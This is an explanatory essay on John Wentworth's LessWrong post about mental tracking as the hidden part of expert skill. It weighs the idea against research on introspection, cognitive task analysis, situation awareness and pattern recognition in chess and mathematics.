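# John Wentworth's "What Are You Tracking In Your Head?": mental tracking as the hidden part of expert skill

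## What the post claims

*What Are You Tracking In Your Head?* is a short essay about expert skill that John Wentworth published on 28 June 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and artificial intelligence. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people mean them to pursue, but the essay requires no background in it. The essay asks why people who are good at something so often fail to pass it on. Wentworth answers that they keep some extra piece of information in mind while they work, which onlookers can't see and which they seldom think to mention.

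Wentworth calls what experts fail to pass on *illegible skill*, meaning skill or knowledge that is hard to transmit by direct explanation. It may be so ingrained that a teacher would not think it important. One commenter asked whether this was just tacit knowledge, an older term for knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The two definitions are more or less the same, but Wentworth also guesses at what the knowledge consists of. He thinks much of it takes one fairly simple form, mental tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date estimate of something in mind during the task.

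A month earlier, Wentworth had used "track" in much the same sense in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), when he described how *E. coli* swims towards sugar. The cell is so small that every reading of the sugar gradient is extremely noisy, so it has to track the gradient over time. An expert reading a room has a similar problem, because one glance isn't enough to judge it.

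TsviBT's *Tracking* (2025), a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, later defined tracking more strictly, as keeping something in mind "as a live variable". Writing a number down now and then is a way to keep track of it, but it isn't tracking in this sense. Tracking takes up some of a person's attention or working memory (the small amount of information a person can hold and use at once) and leaves the person ready to act. Someone tracking that the group must leave in three minutes is already arranging those three minutes around it. The thing tracked doesn't have to be a number. One of TsviBT's examples is tracking one's own confusion about what goals are, which means relying less on the concept for now. Because attention is limited, a person can track only so many things at once. In *Benito's Shortform Feed*, Benito writes of being able to track only a handful of hypotheses, and of sometimes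 choosing one that has no evidence for it yet.

TsviBT's definition is a little hard to reconcile with the essay, since Wentworth writes that experts may be unaware of their own tracking, and a variable that takes up attention should be easy to notice. Perhaps with long practice tracking takes less effort, until experts no longer notice it, in which case the definition fits learners better than experts.

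### The twelve examples

Five of Wentworth's twelve examples concern a state that the expert cannot see. Someone running a machine tracks an estimate of its internal state. Someone in conversation tracks the other person's feelings, worries and real motives, and a speaker tracks the same things less precisely for a whole crowd. A player in a competitive game tracks what the opponents intend and know. A writer tracks how a future reader would respond, and tries to notice where that reader would lose interest.

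Four more examples come from technical work. A programmer writing an algorithm can keep track of a Fermi estimate of its running time, a rough calculation meant only to get the order of magnitude right. In mathematics, physics and programming, people track asymptotic behaviour (what happens to a quantity as the input becomes very large or very small) and types or units (whether something is a length or a time, a number or text). Anyone reading or writing mathematics can track a prototypical example, a concrete and typical case of what an abstract statement describes.

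The first of the remaining three examples is a hard search or optimisation problem, where one tracks the tautest constraint, the one that most limits the solution. A commenter who does this in physics gave two examples: the heat has to go somewhere, and if an object isn't falling over, the net torque on it must be small. In conversation, one can track a second interpretation of a phrase, in case there is a joke in it. While taking in a claim, one tracks the physical process that produced it. When a commenter asked for an example of this, Wentworth described reading a technical paper while keeping a running guess at what really happened in the experiment, separate from the paper's own account. Someone new to a technique may have botched a step, or the abstract may promise to control for a confounder when the obvious way of doing so would not fully work.

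Wentworth writes that the extra information is *usually* an estimate of something not directly observed. The units of an expression are an exception, since anyone can derive them from the page, though most people don't bother. Carrying units through a derivation is bookkeeping, and a programmer can leave much of the same bookkeeping to a type checker, a program that flags code which, say, adds a number to a piece of text. Guessing an opponent's cards, by contrast, is inference under uncertainty. The twelve examples therefore have less in common than the word "tracking" suggests, but in all of them a person could get through the next step of the task without the extra information, and would do it worse.

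The essay mentions units only in a phrase, but a pendulum example shows how tracking them catches errors. A pendulum of length L, making small swings under gravity g, takes a time T = 2π√(L/g) to go back and forth once. Suppose a student misremembers this as 2π√(g/L). Since g is in metres per second squared and L is in metres, g/L is in 1/seconds², and its square root is in 1/seconds. A period has to be in seconds, so a student who is tracking units sees the error as soon as it appears. They can also see how to fix it, because L/g is in seconds squared and its root is in seconds. A student who isn't tracking units puts in 1 metre for L and 9.8 for g and writes down 19.7 seconds, when the right answer is about 2 seconds.

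Tracking asymptotic behaviour would also catch the slip, since the wrong formula implies that longer pendulums swing faster. Neither habit catches every mistake. For example, a student who forgot the factor 2π would still have the units right, because 2π is a pure number. Someone watching the expert would see them frown and invert the fraction, but wouldn't see the check that prompted the correction.

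### What readers added

Wentworth ended by asking readers what they track, and several of the answers are better than his own examples. One commenter extended the point about units to linear algebra. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another, and this commenter first asks which spaces a matrix maps between. Diagonalisation, for example, rewrites a matrix A as PDP⁻¹. Reading from the right, P⁻¹ converts a vector from the original coordinates into coordinates along A's eigenvectors, D stretches it along those directions, and P converts it back. All three matrices are the same size, so a student could multiply them in the wrong order without the arithmetic failing. Someone who tracks the spaces would notice that P was being applied to a vector in the original coordinates instead of one in the eigenvector coordinates.

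When using a knife, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, tracks where the blade would go if it slipped. He pictures a cloud of positions it could reach before he noticed and stopped it. The cloud grows as he pushes harder, and he pays attention when it touches something he doesn't want to cut. He mostly notices that he does this when he watches people who don't. He then thinks that their cloud goes right through their hand, not that their technique is bad.

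About three years after the essay appeared, Miles came back with the example of sterile technique in medicine. The practitioner tracks whether each object in reach is sterile, and applies the rule that a sterile object stops being sterile when it touches a non-sterile one. This is an especially pure case of mental tracking, because the variable has only two values and nothing visible distinguishes a sterile clamp from a contaminated one. It is also an exception to Wentworth's remark that teachers rarely teach such skills explicitly, since medical training drills this one, apparently because a lapse can kill a patient.

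Other commenters pointed out limits to the idea. A professional novelist wrote that when writing fiction they hardly think about the reader and instead track the character's state of mind, sometimes to the point where the character "decides" against the outline. So two good writers may track different things, and a learner who copied the wrong one would gain little. Another reader asked which tasks need no extra tracking and tentatively suggested feeding livestock.

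### Feynman's hairy green ball

Wentworth's main illustration is a story from the physicist Richard Feynman's *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985). At Princeton's graduate school, Feynman teased the mathematicians that they only proved obvious things. He bet them that if they gave him a theorem in terms he understood, he could tell right away whether it was true.

Feynman built an example while the mathematicians talked. A set became a ball, and disjoint sets (sets with no members in common) became two balls. As the mathematicians added conditions, the balls changed colour or grew hair. When they finally stated the theorem, Feynman checked it against his "hairy green ball thing" and called out "False!" if it did not hold.

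Wentworth draws two lessons. First, he suggests that tracking a prototypical example may matter to mathematics about as much as tracking opponents' probable hands matters to poker. Nobody doubts that poker players should track those hands, but Wentworth writes that Feynman's trick probably sounds to many people who have heard of it like one maybe-useful technique among a dozen. The second lesson is that asking experts what they are tracking can reveal more than asking how they do something. A student who asked the young Feynman how he caught errors might get nowhere, because Feynman might assume that everyone pictures examples. He would describe the ball he was picturing if the student instead asked what he was tracking in his head while the mathematicians talked.

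Wentworth's quotation stops at "False!", but the story in *Surely You're Joking* continues. The mathematicians, whose theorem is true, are delighted. Feynman lets them enjoy it for a while, then gives his counterexample, and they realise they forgot to tell him one of the conditions. In this telling, the ball helped Feynman catch a gap in the explanation, not a mistake in the mathematics. That is still useful for a listener, but it is less than the effortless error-spotting for which Wentworth's imagined student admires Feynman.

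The same pages include a case where the concrete picture misled Feynman. The mathematicians asked him whether one could cut an orange into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into something as big as the sun. Feynman said it was impossible, and they triumphantly cited a theorem proving that one can. He replied that they had said an orange, which can't be cut finer than its atoms. But the theorem doesn't assume that the object is made of atoms. An example helps test a claim only if the person using it knows which of its features the claim is about.

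Some caution about the source is also fair. In the comments on another LessWrong post, *How The Fuck Did Feynman Get Here !?*, one reader objected that keeping examples in mind is ordinary advice in mathematics, and another distrusted scientists' stories about how they made their discoveries. The first objection barely weakens Wentworth's argument, because a habit can be routine among good mathematicians and still unknown to most of their students, which is roughly the situation he describes.

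### Five claims

Wentworth moves quickly from the examples to advice, and on the way he makes five claims that could be true or false separately:

1. Experts track information that an onlooker cannot see.
2. This tracking accounts for most of the value of illegible skill, across a wide variety of fields.
3. The kinds of tracking that a reader finds unfamiliar matter about as much, for their own tasks, as the familiar kinds do for theirs.
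4. Experts can report what they track, if somebody asks.
5. Tracking pays off most for people with high general mental ability, or *g*, the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests.

The claim that experts track unseen things is the easiest to accept, and the twelve examples provide most of the support it needs. The claim that tracking may be most of the value of illegible skill is far bolder. Wentworth bases it on personal experience and offers it as a hypothesis to explore, without trying to prove it. It is easy to misread as a claim about all expertise. He thinks illegible skill is plausibly the majority of expertise, so if both majorities were bare ones, tracking would make up little more than a quarter of the whole (½ × ½ = ¼), which would still be a lot for a single habit.

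Wentworth calls the claim about unfamiliar kinds of tracking his most important takeaway. He expects readers to recognise a few items on his list and think them hugely important, but to find the others only vaguely useful. He thinks this difference reflects familiarity more than value. He may be right, but people may also have picked up the kinds of tracking that are useful in their own work and passed over the rest, in which case their lukewarm reaction would be evidence of what would help them in particular. Readers can't tell from the list alone which explanation is correct, but trying an unfamiliar item for a few weeks might show them and would take little effort.

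Wentworth claims that experts can report what they track, so his hypothesis also offers a method for uncovering their skills. He thinks these skills stay illegible mainly because nobody thinks to look for them, and that people have "quite a bit of introspective access" to what they track. Several commenters immediately doubted this. He relates tracking to *g* by suggesting that a person who can barely follow what is going on has no capacity left to track anything extra. This may also be why ordinary teaching neglects tracking, he suggests, since teaching it would help the median student less.

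### Reception

LessWrong's moderators featured ("curated") the essay on 1 July 2022, three days after it appeared. They pick about three posts a week for this, according to the site's FAQ as quoted by the user Grays Boron. The essay also did well in the site's 2022 Review, an annual exercise in which members nominate and review posts from a past year and vote on which were most important. LessWrong published 5,330 posts in 2022, and 168 reached the final vote. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024) numbers Wentworth's essay 18, counting from 0, so it came 19th of the 161 posts listed. With 333 people voting, that is decent evidence that regular readers of the site found the idea useful, though they were not voting on whether tracking makes up most of illegible skill.

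One reader called the concept important but "sort of... incomplete", and wanted to know how to notice that an expert has such a skill and which questions would draw out the details. The moderator who announced the post's curation had a similar reservation, saying that some experts can introspect fairly well while others are tracking so much that they struggle to put it into words.

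## Can experts say what they are tracking?

Wentworth thinks experts can mostly say what they are tracking, and that mental tracking is "not actually that hard to figure out" once people look for it. If he is right, a student with access to a good mentor may only need to ask a different question.

The usual question, "How did you do that?", is hard to answer because experts need a theory of which of their habits produced the result. To answer "What were you tracking in your head?", they only need to describe what they had in mind at the time, such as the ball Feynman pictured.

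One commenter on the essay had trained lawyers to conduct jury trials and felt that the skill was unteachable. They remembered telling trainees things like "it takes extreme observation". Yet in the same comment they listed what a lawyer has to follow during a trial: the jury as a whole, individual jurors, the judge, the witnesses, opposing counsel, both sides' stories and the rules of evidence, all of them changing at once. That list would help a trainee more than "extreme observation" because they could start practising with it immediately.

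### Doubts in the comments

The commenter Algon agreed that illegible skills rely on tracking things that aren't obvious, but doubted that asking experts about them would be enough, because experts have usually forgotten how much a novice doesn't know and may skip what the novice most needs to hear. Raemon, the moderator who announced the essay's curation, agreed, thinking of overloaded experts. Another commenter, demarquis, thought that how much learners get from the answer depends on how much their knowledge already overlaps with the expert's, so those who already know a lot will gain the most from questioning a master.

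The commenter shminux raised a more damaging objection, comparing the question to asking a centipede how it walks. Feynman, shminux wrote, was unusually introspective, so ordinary people can't easily follow his example. If most experts are like the centipede, rewording the question won't help, because they have nothing to report. Algon, Raemon and demarquis raised less serious doubts, which a better interview or a better prepared learner might resolve.

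### Polanyi's reasons for the silence

The commenter who asked whether Wentworth had just renamed tacit knowledge was referring to a concept from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick a familiar face out of thousands but usually can't say how they recognise it.

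Polanyi explains this by distinguishing what a person attends *from* and what they attend *to*. Someone feeling their way through a dark cave with a stick relies only on the pressure of the stick against their palm, but attends to the rock at the far end. If they start to examine the pressure, they may lose track of the rock, much as pianists who concentrate on their fingers may stumble. So some knowledge goes unspoken because people use it without examining it, whether or not anyone asks about it.

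Wentworth agrees with Polanyi that experts rely on knowledge they haven't put into words, but disagrees about why. He attributes it mostly to neglect. The disagreement shrinks in light of what commenters managed to describe. When Robert Miles uses a knife, he relies on the feel of the handle and the resistance of the material to attend to the cloud of places the blade could reach. He describes the cloud easily, but he doesn't explain how the pressure in his hand tells him its size, and he probably couldn't. Wentworth's question may therefore reveal what an expert estimates but not how, which the learner would still have to pick up through practice.

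In a similar case that Polanyi discusses, witnesses who can't describe a face can still build a good likeness of it if the police give them pictures of noses, mouths and other features to choose from. Polanyi grants that this communicates much of what the witnesses know, but they still can't say how they match the pictures to their memory.

### When people are wrong about their own minds

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects many good reasons to distrust people's accounts of their own thinking. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone said it hadn't mattered.

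In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, learning the pairs doubled the frequency of such answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

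The case closest to expert work is an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords moving, and typically within 45 seconds they had tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Slightly less than a third of them mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some of them a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of these people said that it had helped them and that the real hint had played no part.

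In all three experiments, people were wrong about what *caused* their behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know other things about their own minds, such as what they are paying attention to, and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson don't doubt that he had the image, and allow that it may have helped, but they deny that it was the process by which he solved the problem.

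This is mostly good news for Wentworth, because he is asking about attention, not causes. Even Nisbett and Wilson would trust a report like Feynman's that he was picturing a hairy green ball. But his word is much weaker evidence about whether picturing the ball is why he caught errors. Wentworth's personal experience is likewise weaker evidence for his view that tracking is arguably the central piece of most of the tasks on his list.

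Experts may also be better than shoppers at reporting the causes of their judgements, partly because they have been taught rules they can repeat. Nisbett and Wilson expect car mechanics to be fairly accurate about how they weigh signs of ignition trouble against signs of carburettor trouble, because mechanics learn explicit rules for this. A mechanic who answers accurately may therefore just be reciting the rules. Nisbett and Wilson suggest comparing what people say about their own judgement with what they say about a colleague's, or with what they learned in training. A learner can use the same check on a mentor: if the mentor's answer matches the textbook, the learner hasn't yet found out what the mentor does beyond it.

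*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review was selective, and that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the pair's stocking experiment misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about. Wentworth's method doesn't depend much on who is right, because both sides accept that people can report what they were attending to.

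The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon answered Nisbett and Wilson by arguing that people can report quite well what they are attending to if they say it aloud while they work. Just after a short task, people still remember much of it. If researchers ask much later, or ask for reasons, people fill the gaps with inference. Later laboratory experiments found substantial forgetting or invention in after-the-fact accounts of every task they covered.

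So the answer to Wentworth's question depends heavily on when someone asks it. Feynman could describe the ball from fresh memory if a student asked him right after he talked with the mathematicians, but thirty years later he would mostly give a theory of his own skill.

### What surgeons leave out

Good timing doesn't help with steps that never reach attention. With enough practice, people do parts of a task automatically, and on Ericsson and Simon's account they can then report little about those parts. This is a serious problem for teaching. Sullivan, Clark and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens the airway through the front of the neck, and compared each lesson with a list of 46 steps compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73%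 of the decisions.

The researchers also interviewed the same three surgeons. Without prompting, the surgeons described 44% of the steps on average, and structured questions raised this to 66%. Three surgeons is a tiny sample, but the result partly supports both Wentworth and his critics. The questions brought out about ten steps that the surgeons knew but hadn't mentioned. Even with trained interviewers, a typical surgeon's account still lacked a third of the list, which is a good reason to question more than one expert.

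### Applied Cognitive Task Analysis

The surgeon interviews were a form of *cognitive task analysis*, a family of interview and observation methods for finding out what experts notice, judge and decide. Algon recommended a simplified version, Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA), and quoted a blog's summary of it. Wentworth replied that he had been suspicious of the method at first, and praised the blog.

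ACTA, which consists of three kinds of interview and a table, came out of a US Navy project in the 1990s. The Navy wanted its course designers to capture experts' judgement as well as their procedures, but the established technique, the Critical Decision Method, took a lot of practice. In that method, the interviewer spends up to two hours on a single difficult incident. Laura Militello led the team that developed ACTA as an easier alternative, and she and Robert Hutton published it in *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)* (1998).

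For the *task diagram*, the interviewer asks the expert to break the task into three to six steps, then say which ones require judgement, assessment or problem solving. This usually takes 20 minutes or less. The limit on steps keeps the expert from trying to describe everything at once, which should help with the overloaded experts Raemon worried about.

In the *knowledge audit*, the interviewer goes through the ways experts tend to differ from novices, such as noticing what others miss, seeing where a situation is heading and improvising, and asks for a real example of each. Commoncog's *An Easier Method for Extracting Tacit Knowledge*, the blog post that Algon quoted, lists one question that is nearly the same as Wentworth's: "What are the major elements you have to know and keep track of?" The interviewer then asks which cues and strategies the expert relied on, and why a novice would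 find this hard. To answer that last question, experts have to think about what Algon says they have forgotten.

*Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) includes a sample audit about searching a building after an explosion. Novices learn to start at the source and work outwards, but the fire commander starts where people are most likely to be. The commander and the rest of the team also stop and hold their breath so that the noise of their breathing apparatus doesn't drown out the sound of a victim breathing, though an onlooker would only see them standing still.

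In the *simulation interview*, the expert works through a challenging scenario, which can be as simple as a page of text, and picks out the main events and decisions. For each one, the interviewer asks what the expert would do, what they think is going on, which cues they are using and what mistakes an inexperienced person might make. The scenario gives experts something concrete to react to, so they don't need Feynman's talent for introspection to get started. The interviewer can also give several experts the same scenario and see where they disagree.

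Finally, the interviewer combines the notes from several experts in a *cognitive demands table*. Each row lists one difficult part of the task, why it is difficult, the common errors, and the cues and strategies that experts use. Commoncog presents the interviews as a sequence, but Militello (2026) writes that researchers can use any of them separately, depending on the project, in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*. Commoncog also warns that Militello and Hutton designed ACTA for people who build courses and software, so someone who only wants to learn a colleague's skill will have to adapt it.

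### Does it beat simply asking?

To test ACTA, Militello and colleagues recruited 23 graduate students who knew nothing about the jobs they would study. Twelve interviewed fire commanders, and eleven interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians, who analyse signals for threats. All the students attended a two-hour introduction to cognitive task analysis. About half then took a six-hour ACTA workshop, while the others planned their interviews however they liked. Each student led one interview, watched another, and then spent four hours writing learning objectives and revising a training manual.

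The students who used ACTA did well, at least on firefighting. Expert raters judged 92% of their learning objectives accurate, and thought that only experienced people would be likely to know 95% of the material in their cognitive demands tables. In electronic warfare, raters thought the same of 90% of the table material, but judged only 54% of the learning objectives accurate. The researchers suspected that the technical vocabulary had confused the students, since the raters could sometimes tell what a student must have meant. As demarquis would have predicted, the experts had given the students valuable material, but the students didn't know enough to write it down correctly.

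But the students who had planned their own interviews did about as well, which surprised Militello and colleagues. The ACTA students felt more confident about leading an interview (4.18 out of 5, against 3.25). The researchers could have missed a real advantage, because there were so few students and they varied a lot in how comfortable they were as interviewers. They also point out that everyone had learned in the introduction how to fill in a cognitive demands table, and that some of the students without ACTA training may have built their interviews around it.

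If so, the result somewhat supports Wentworth's advice, since the group without ACTA training did roughly what he recommends. Once they knew what sort of thing to look for, they put questions to experts in their own words. The result also counts somewhat against the idea that a learner needs the full ACTA procedure. Militello's 2026 thesis reports the evaluation's favourable findings but leaves out this comparison. It does show that researchers find ACTA useful, listing 27 journal articles that used it between 2000 and 2022. It also cites work on the older Critical Decision Method in which experts described the same incidents in the same way three and five months later. That makes it less likely that they were inventing details on the spot, though people can repeat a mistaken story consistently.

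Nobody in the ACTA evaluation went on to train firefighters with the revised manuals. The best evidence of the effect on learners is a 2013 meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon, who pooled controlled studies of training based on cognitive task analysis in general. On average, these trainees scored 0.871 standard deviations higher (Hedges's *g*) than those whose training content came from other methods, which is a large advantage. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee in the cognitive task analysis group would outscore about 81% of the comparison group. The benefit varied substantially with the method and the setting, so one conversation with a mentor won't necessarily produce the same gain.

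### Thinking aloud

A teacher can also say what they are tracking before anyone asks. In the 1980s, Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman built a teaching method around this, called *cognitive apprenticeship*. An apprentice tailor can learn a lot by watching the master's hands, but a pupil who watches someone write an essay sees almost none of the thinking involved. So the teacher thinks aloud while doing the task. The pupils then try it themselves with help that the teacher gradually withdraws, and they describe their own thinking to compare it with the teacher's.

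One commenter on Wentworth's essay quoted an example in which a writer thinks aloud for students about whether today's rock stars are more talented than musicians of long ago. The students chose the topic, so the writer had no chance to prepare a tidier version. The writer can think only of David Bowie and Mick Jagger, whom many readers wouldn't accept as modern. The writer doubts the claim but sees no way to argue about it, then finds a way into the essay by asking whether "talent" means musical ability or the ability to entertain. The students hear the writer tracking a reader's likely objection and a shortage of material, neither of which would be visible in the finished essay.

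Thinking aloud also nearly meets the conditions under which Ericsson and Simon trust verbal reports, as long as the teacher doesn't stop to justify each thought. It only works when the task leaves room for talking. Driving instructors can give a running commentary at the wheel, but a lawyer can't give one in front of a jury, and would have to use a mock trial or take a trainee's questions as soon as the court adjourns.

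## Is tracking what makes experts good, and who can learn it?

Experts could accurately describe what they track and still owe most of their skill to something else. The research closest to Wentworth's view is *Seeing the Invisible* (1993), in which the psychologists Gary Klein and Robert Hoffman argue that experts notice things novices miss, such as when something they expected is absent, whether a situation is typical, how it probably came about and where it is heading.

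Klein's best-known case, from *Sources of Power* (1998), is a fire lieutenant who led a hose crew into a house with a kitchen fire. They sprayed the fire, but it didn't die down as it should have. The living room was also too hot for such a small fire, and the fire was oddly quiet. The lieutenant felt uneasy and ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. Klein thinks he had been comparing the fire with how he expected it to behave, but the lieutenant himself credited extrasensory perception. The case supports Wentworth's claim that experts track things in their heads, but not that they can report what they track.

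A story like this can't show how much tracking contributes to skill in general, partly because nobody retells the times when a lieutenant felt uneasy and nothing happened.

### Situation awareness

Researchers who study pilots, air traffic controllers and other operators have spent decades measuring something close to mental tracking. They call it *situation awareness*, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening in a changing system, what it means and what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. For a driver, seeing a ball roll into the road is perception, realising that a child is probably chasing it is comprehension, and expecting the child to run out from behind a parked van is projection.

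Endsley's test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. While an operator works in a simulator, the researcher freezes it without warning and blanks the displays. The operator then answers questions such as which two aircraft will soon be too close together, and the researcher checks the answers against what was happening in the simulation. This is much like asking experts what they are tracking, except that the researcher can check the answers and has decided in advance what is worth tracking.

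An alternative technique, SPAM, leaves the displays on. In 1999 research for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, air traffic control instructors handled simulated traffic under both techniques. An instructor can do well on SPAM by knowing where to look, without holding the answer in mind. That may be good enough for some tasks, and it takes less attention.

Endsley's review of the research reported strong links between awareness and performance. Her average correlations for three ways of measuring awareness work out to 0.46 overall, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that she had averaged only the results that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they used all 241 results reported in 38 of the same papers, the average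 fell to 0.29.

Endsley had also given a paper full marks if it contained at least one significant result. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that if the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has the typical 24 participants, a single comparison has a 41% chance of reaching significance. With three comparisons, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%. Most such papers would therefore get full marks, even though each comparison is more likely than not to miss significance.

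Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) then systematically searched the literature and pooled 678 results from 77 papers. The average correlation was 0.26, which means that differences in measured awareness are associated with only about 7% of the variation in performance (0.26 squared). The plausible range for individual results ran from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a positive link, which it describes as moderate.

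This is much less than we would expect if tracking were most of the value of illegible skill. The true link may be stronger, because a few questions measure awareness only crudely and may be the wrong ones. For example, the novelist who tracks characters would do badly on a test about readers. A correlation also misses the benefit of tracking anything that all the operators in a study track equally well.

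On the other hand, tracking and skill may be correlated partly because skill makes tracking easier. One of Wentworth's commenters keeps a mental map in history class of when and why things happened and what resulted. They do more of this tracking in subjects they find easy, and wondered whether it makes those subjects easy or whether they just have more room for it when a subject is easy.

Comparing experts with novices at least shows whether experts are better at tracking. Crundall adapted SAGAT to test whether drivers could predict the next hazard, and experienced drivers did better than novices.

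### Stored patterns

Experienced drivers may predict better simply because they have seen so many similar roads. On this rival account, experts mostly recognise patterns they have stored. The classic evidence is a 1973 study by William Chase and Herbert Simon. They showed chess positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly when the positions came from real games, compared with 8 for the club player and 4 for the beginner. The master did no better than the beginner when the pieces were scattered at random.

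If the master simply had a better memory, it should have helped with the random boards too. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see and remember familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*. Later experiments with more players found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar groups appear by chance.

In Chase and Simon's account, a familiar pattern can also bring a good move to mind. A student who asked a chess master what they were tracking might learn little, because the student lacks the thousands of patterns the master knows. This is not only true of games and driving. Kellman and Massey (2013), in *Perceptual Learning, Cognition, and Expertise*, argue that theorists and teachers have underestimated how much learning to pick out patterns matters in abstract and symbolic subjects.

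### The polynomial problem

Wentworth encountered the rival account when Kaj Sotala posted a problem from the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld in the comments. If you reverse the order of a polynomial P's coefficients to get another polynomial, Q, how are the roots of P (the values of x that make it zero) related to the roots of Q?

Schoenfeld's model solution shows students how an expert might explore this. He first tries a general quadratic, but the formulas for the roots don't suggest much, so he gives that approach another minute or two. He then looks at the linear case, where ax + b has the root −b/a and bx + a has the root −a/b. These are reciprocals, but he doesn't make much of it yet. Next he picks a quadratic that is easy to factor:

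P(x) = x² + 5x + 6 = (x + 2)(x + 3), with roots −2 and −3

Q(x) = 6x² + 5x + 1 = (2x + 1)(3x + 1), with roots −1/2 and −1/3

The roots are reciprocals again. After another example he is confident enough to look for a proof.

There is also a shortcut. Replacing x with 1/x in P and multiplying by x² reverses the coefficients:

x²P(1/x) = x²(1/x² + 5/x + 6) = 1 + 5x + 6x² = Q(x)

If r is a root of P, then Q(1/r) = P(r)/r² = 0, so 1/r is a root of Q. The same argument works for a polynomial of any degree n, with xⁿ in place of x², as long as zero isn't a root of P.

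Wentworth tried to trace his own thoughts on the problem and reported that the whole process had taken only a few seconds. He gave "+1 point" to the "bag of tricks" model of expertise, which holds that experts are good because they know a lot of tricks. This is a concession, because keeping an example in mind is the habit his essay illustrates at greatest length, yet he did better on this mathematics problem by knowing a trick. If most problems were like this, tracking could hardly be the main part of illegible skill in mathematics.

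But a single problem is thin evidence, and Schoenfeld wrote his solution for people who don't know the trick, as researchers often don't. Knowing a trick also isn't enough, because one has to notice when it applies. *How Experts Differ from Novices* quotes Simon's complaint that textbooks are much better at stating laws than at explaining when the laws are useful.

Schoenfeld also keeps track of whether his approach is making progress. He found that students often picked an approach quickly and stuck with it until they ran out of time, even when they knew all the mathematics they needed. In his courses he interrupted them to ask what they were doing, why, and how it would help, and he reported that by the end they persisted with unproductive approaches far less often. One of Wentworth's commenters was surprised that the essay left out tracking one's purpose, which they considered arguably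 the most important skill they had learned from LessWrong's founding essays.

Recognition and tracking can also be parts of one process. Klein's lieutenant recognised a kitchen fire, so he expected it to behave like one, and he was alarmed when it didn't. Blindfold chess is a clearer example. The players can't see a board, so they must update the whole position in their heads after every move. If 24 pieces fall into familiar groups of four, a master has six things to track, while a beginner has 24. A learner may therefore be unable to track what an expert tracks until they have learned the patterns.

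### Spare capacity and practice

Wentworth expects people with high *g* to benefit most from tracking, because they have capacity to spare while they work. Rami Rustom replied that tracking takes less effort with practice, so people need spare capacity only for things they have just begun to track. Linda Linsefors answered that research is seldom repetitive enough for practice to have that effect.

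Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch's theory of *long-term working memory* (1995) explains how Rustom could be right. They argue that experts store information in long-term memory as they work, and keep in ordinary working memory only the cues for retrieving it. One of their examples is a student who practised memorising digits for more than 200 hours and went from recalling about 7 at a time to about 80. He was a keen runner and turned the digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to a record mile. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could remember only about 6.

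The student had become very good at remembering digits, but his general working memory had not grown. That casts doubt on another commenter's idea that dual n-back, a working memory exercise, might help people track more things of every kind.

People can also make tracking cheaper by finding a better quantity to track. In combat strategy games, one commenter tries to maximise a single ratio:

(my rate of damage × damage I can take) ÷ (enemy's rate of damage × damage I need to cause)

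My survival time is the damage I can take divided by the enemy's damage rate. The time I need to win is the damage I need to cause divided by my own damage rate. The commenter's ratio is my survival time divided by the time I need to win, so I win if it is above 1 and the rates stay the same. This player watches one number instead of four, and found it with some algebra rather than hundreds of hours of practice.

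Linsefors also has a good point. Ericsson and Kintsch's experts had practised extensively in fields where they could foresee what information they would need later, which is often impossible in research. But the effort required depends on what a researcher is tracking. Units come up in every physics derivation, however new the problem, so checking them can become nearly effortless. Guessing what really happened in an unfamiliar experiment probably continues to take a lot of effort.

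Some tracking seems to take a lot of mental effort even after years of repetition. Isler, Starkey and Williamson, in *Video-based road commentary training improves hazard perception of young drivers*, describe a 1999 experiment by McKenna and Farrand in which drivers looked for hazards while making up random sequences of letters. The extra task greatly impaired everyone's performance, and could make experienced drivers perform well below the level of novices.

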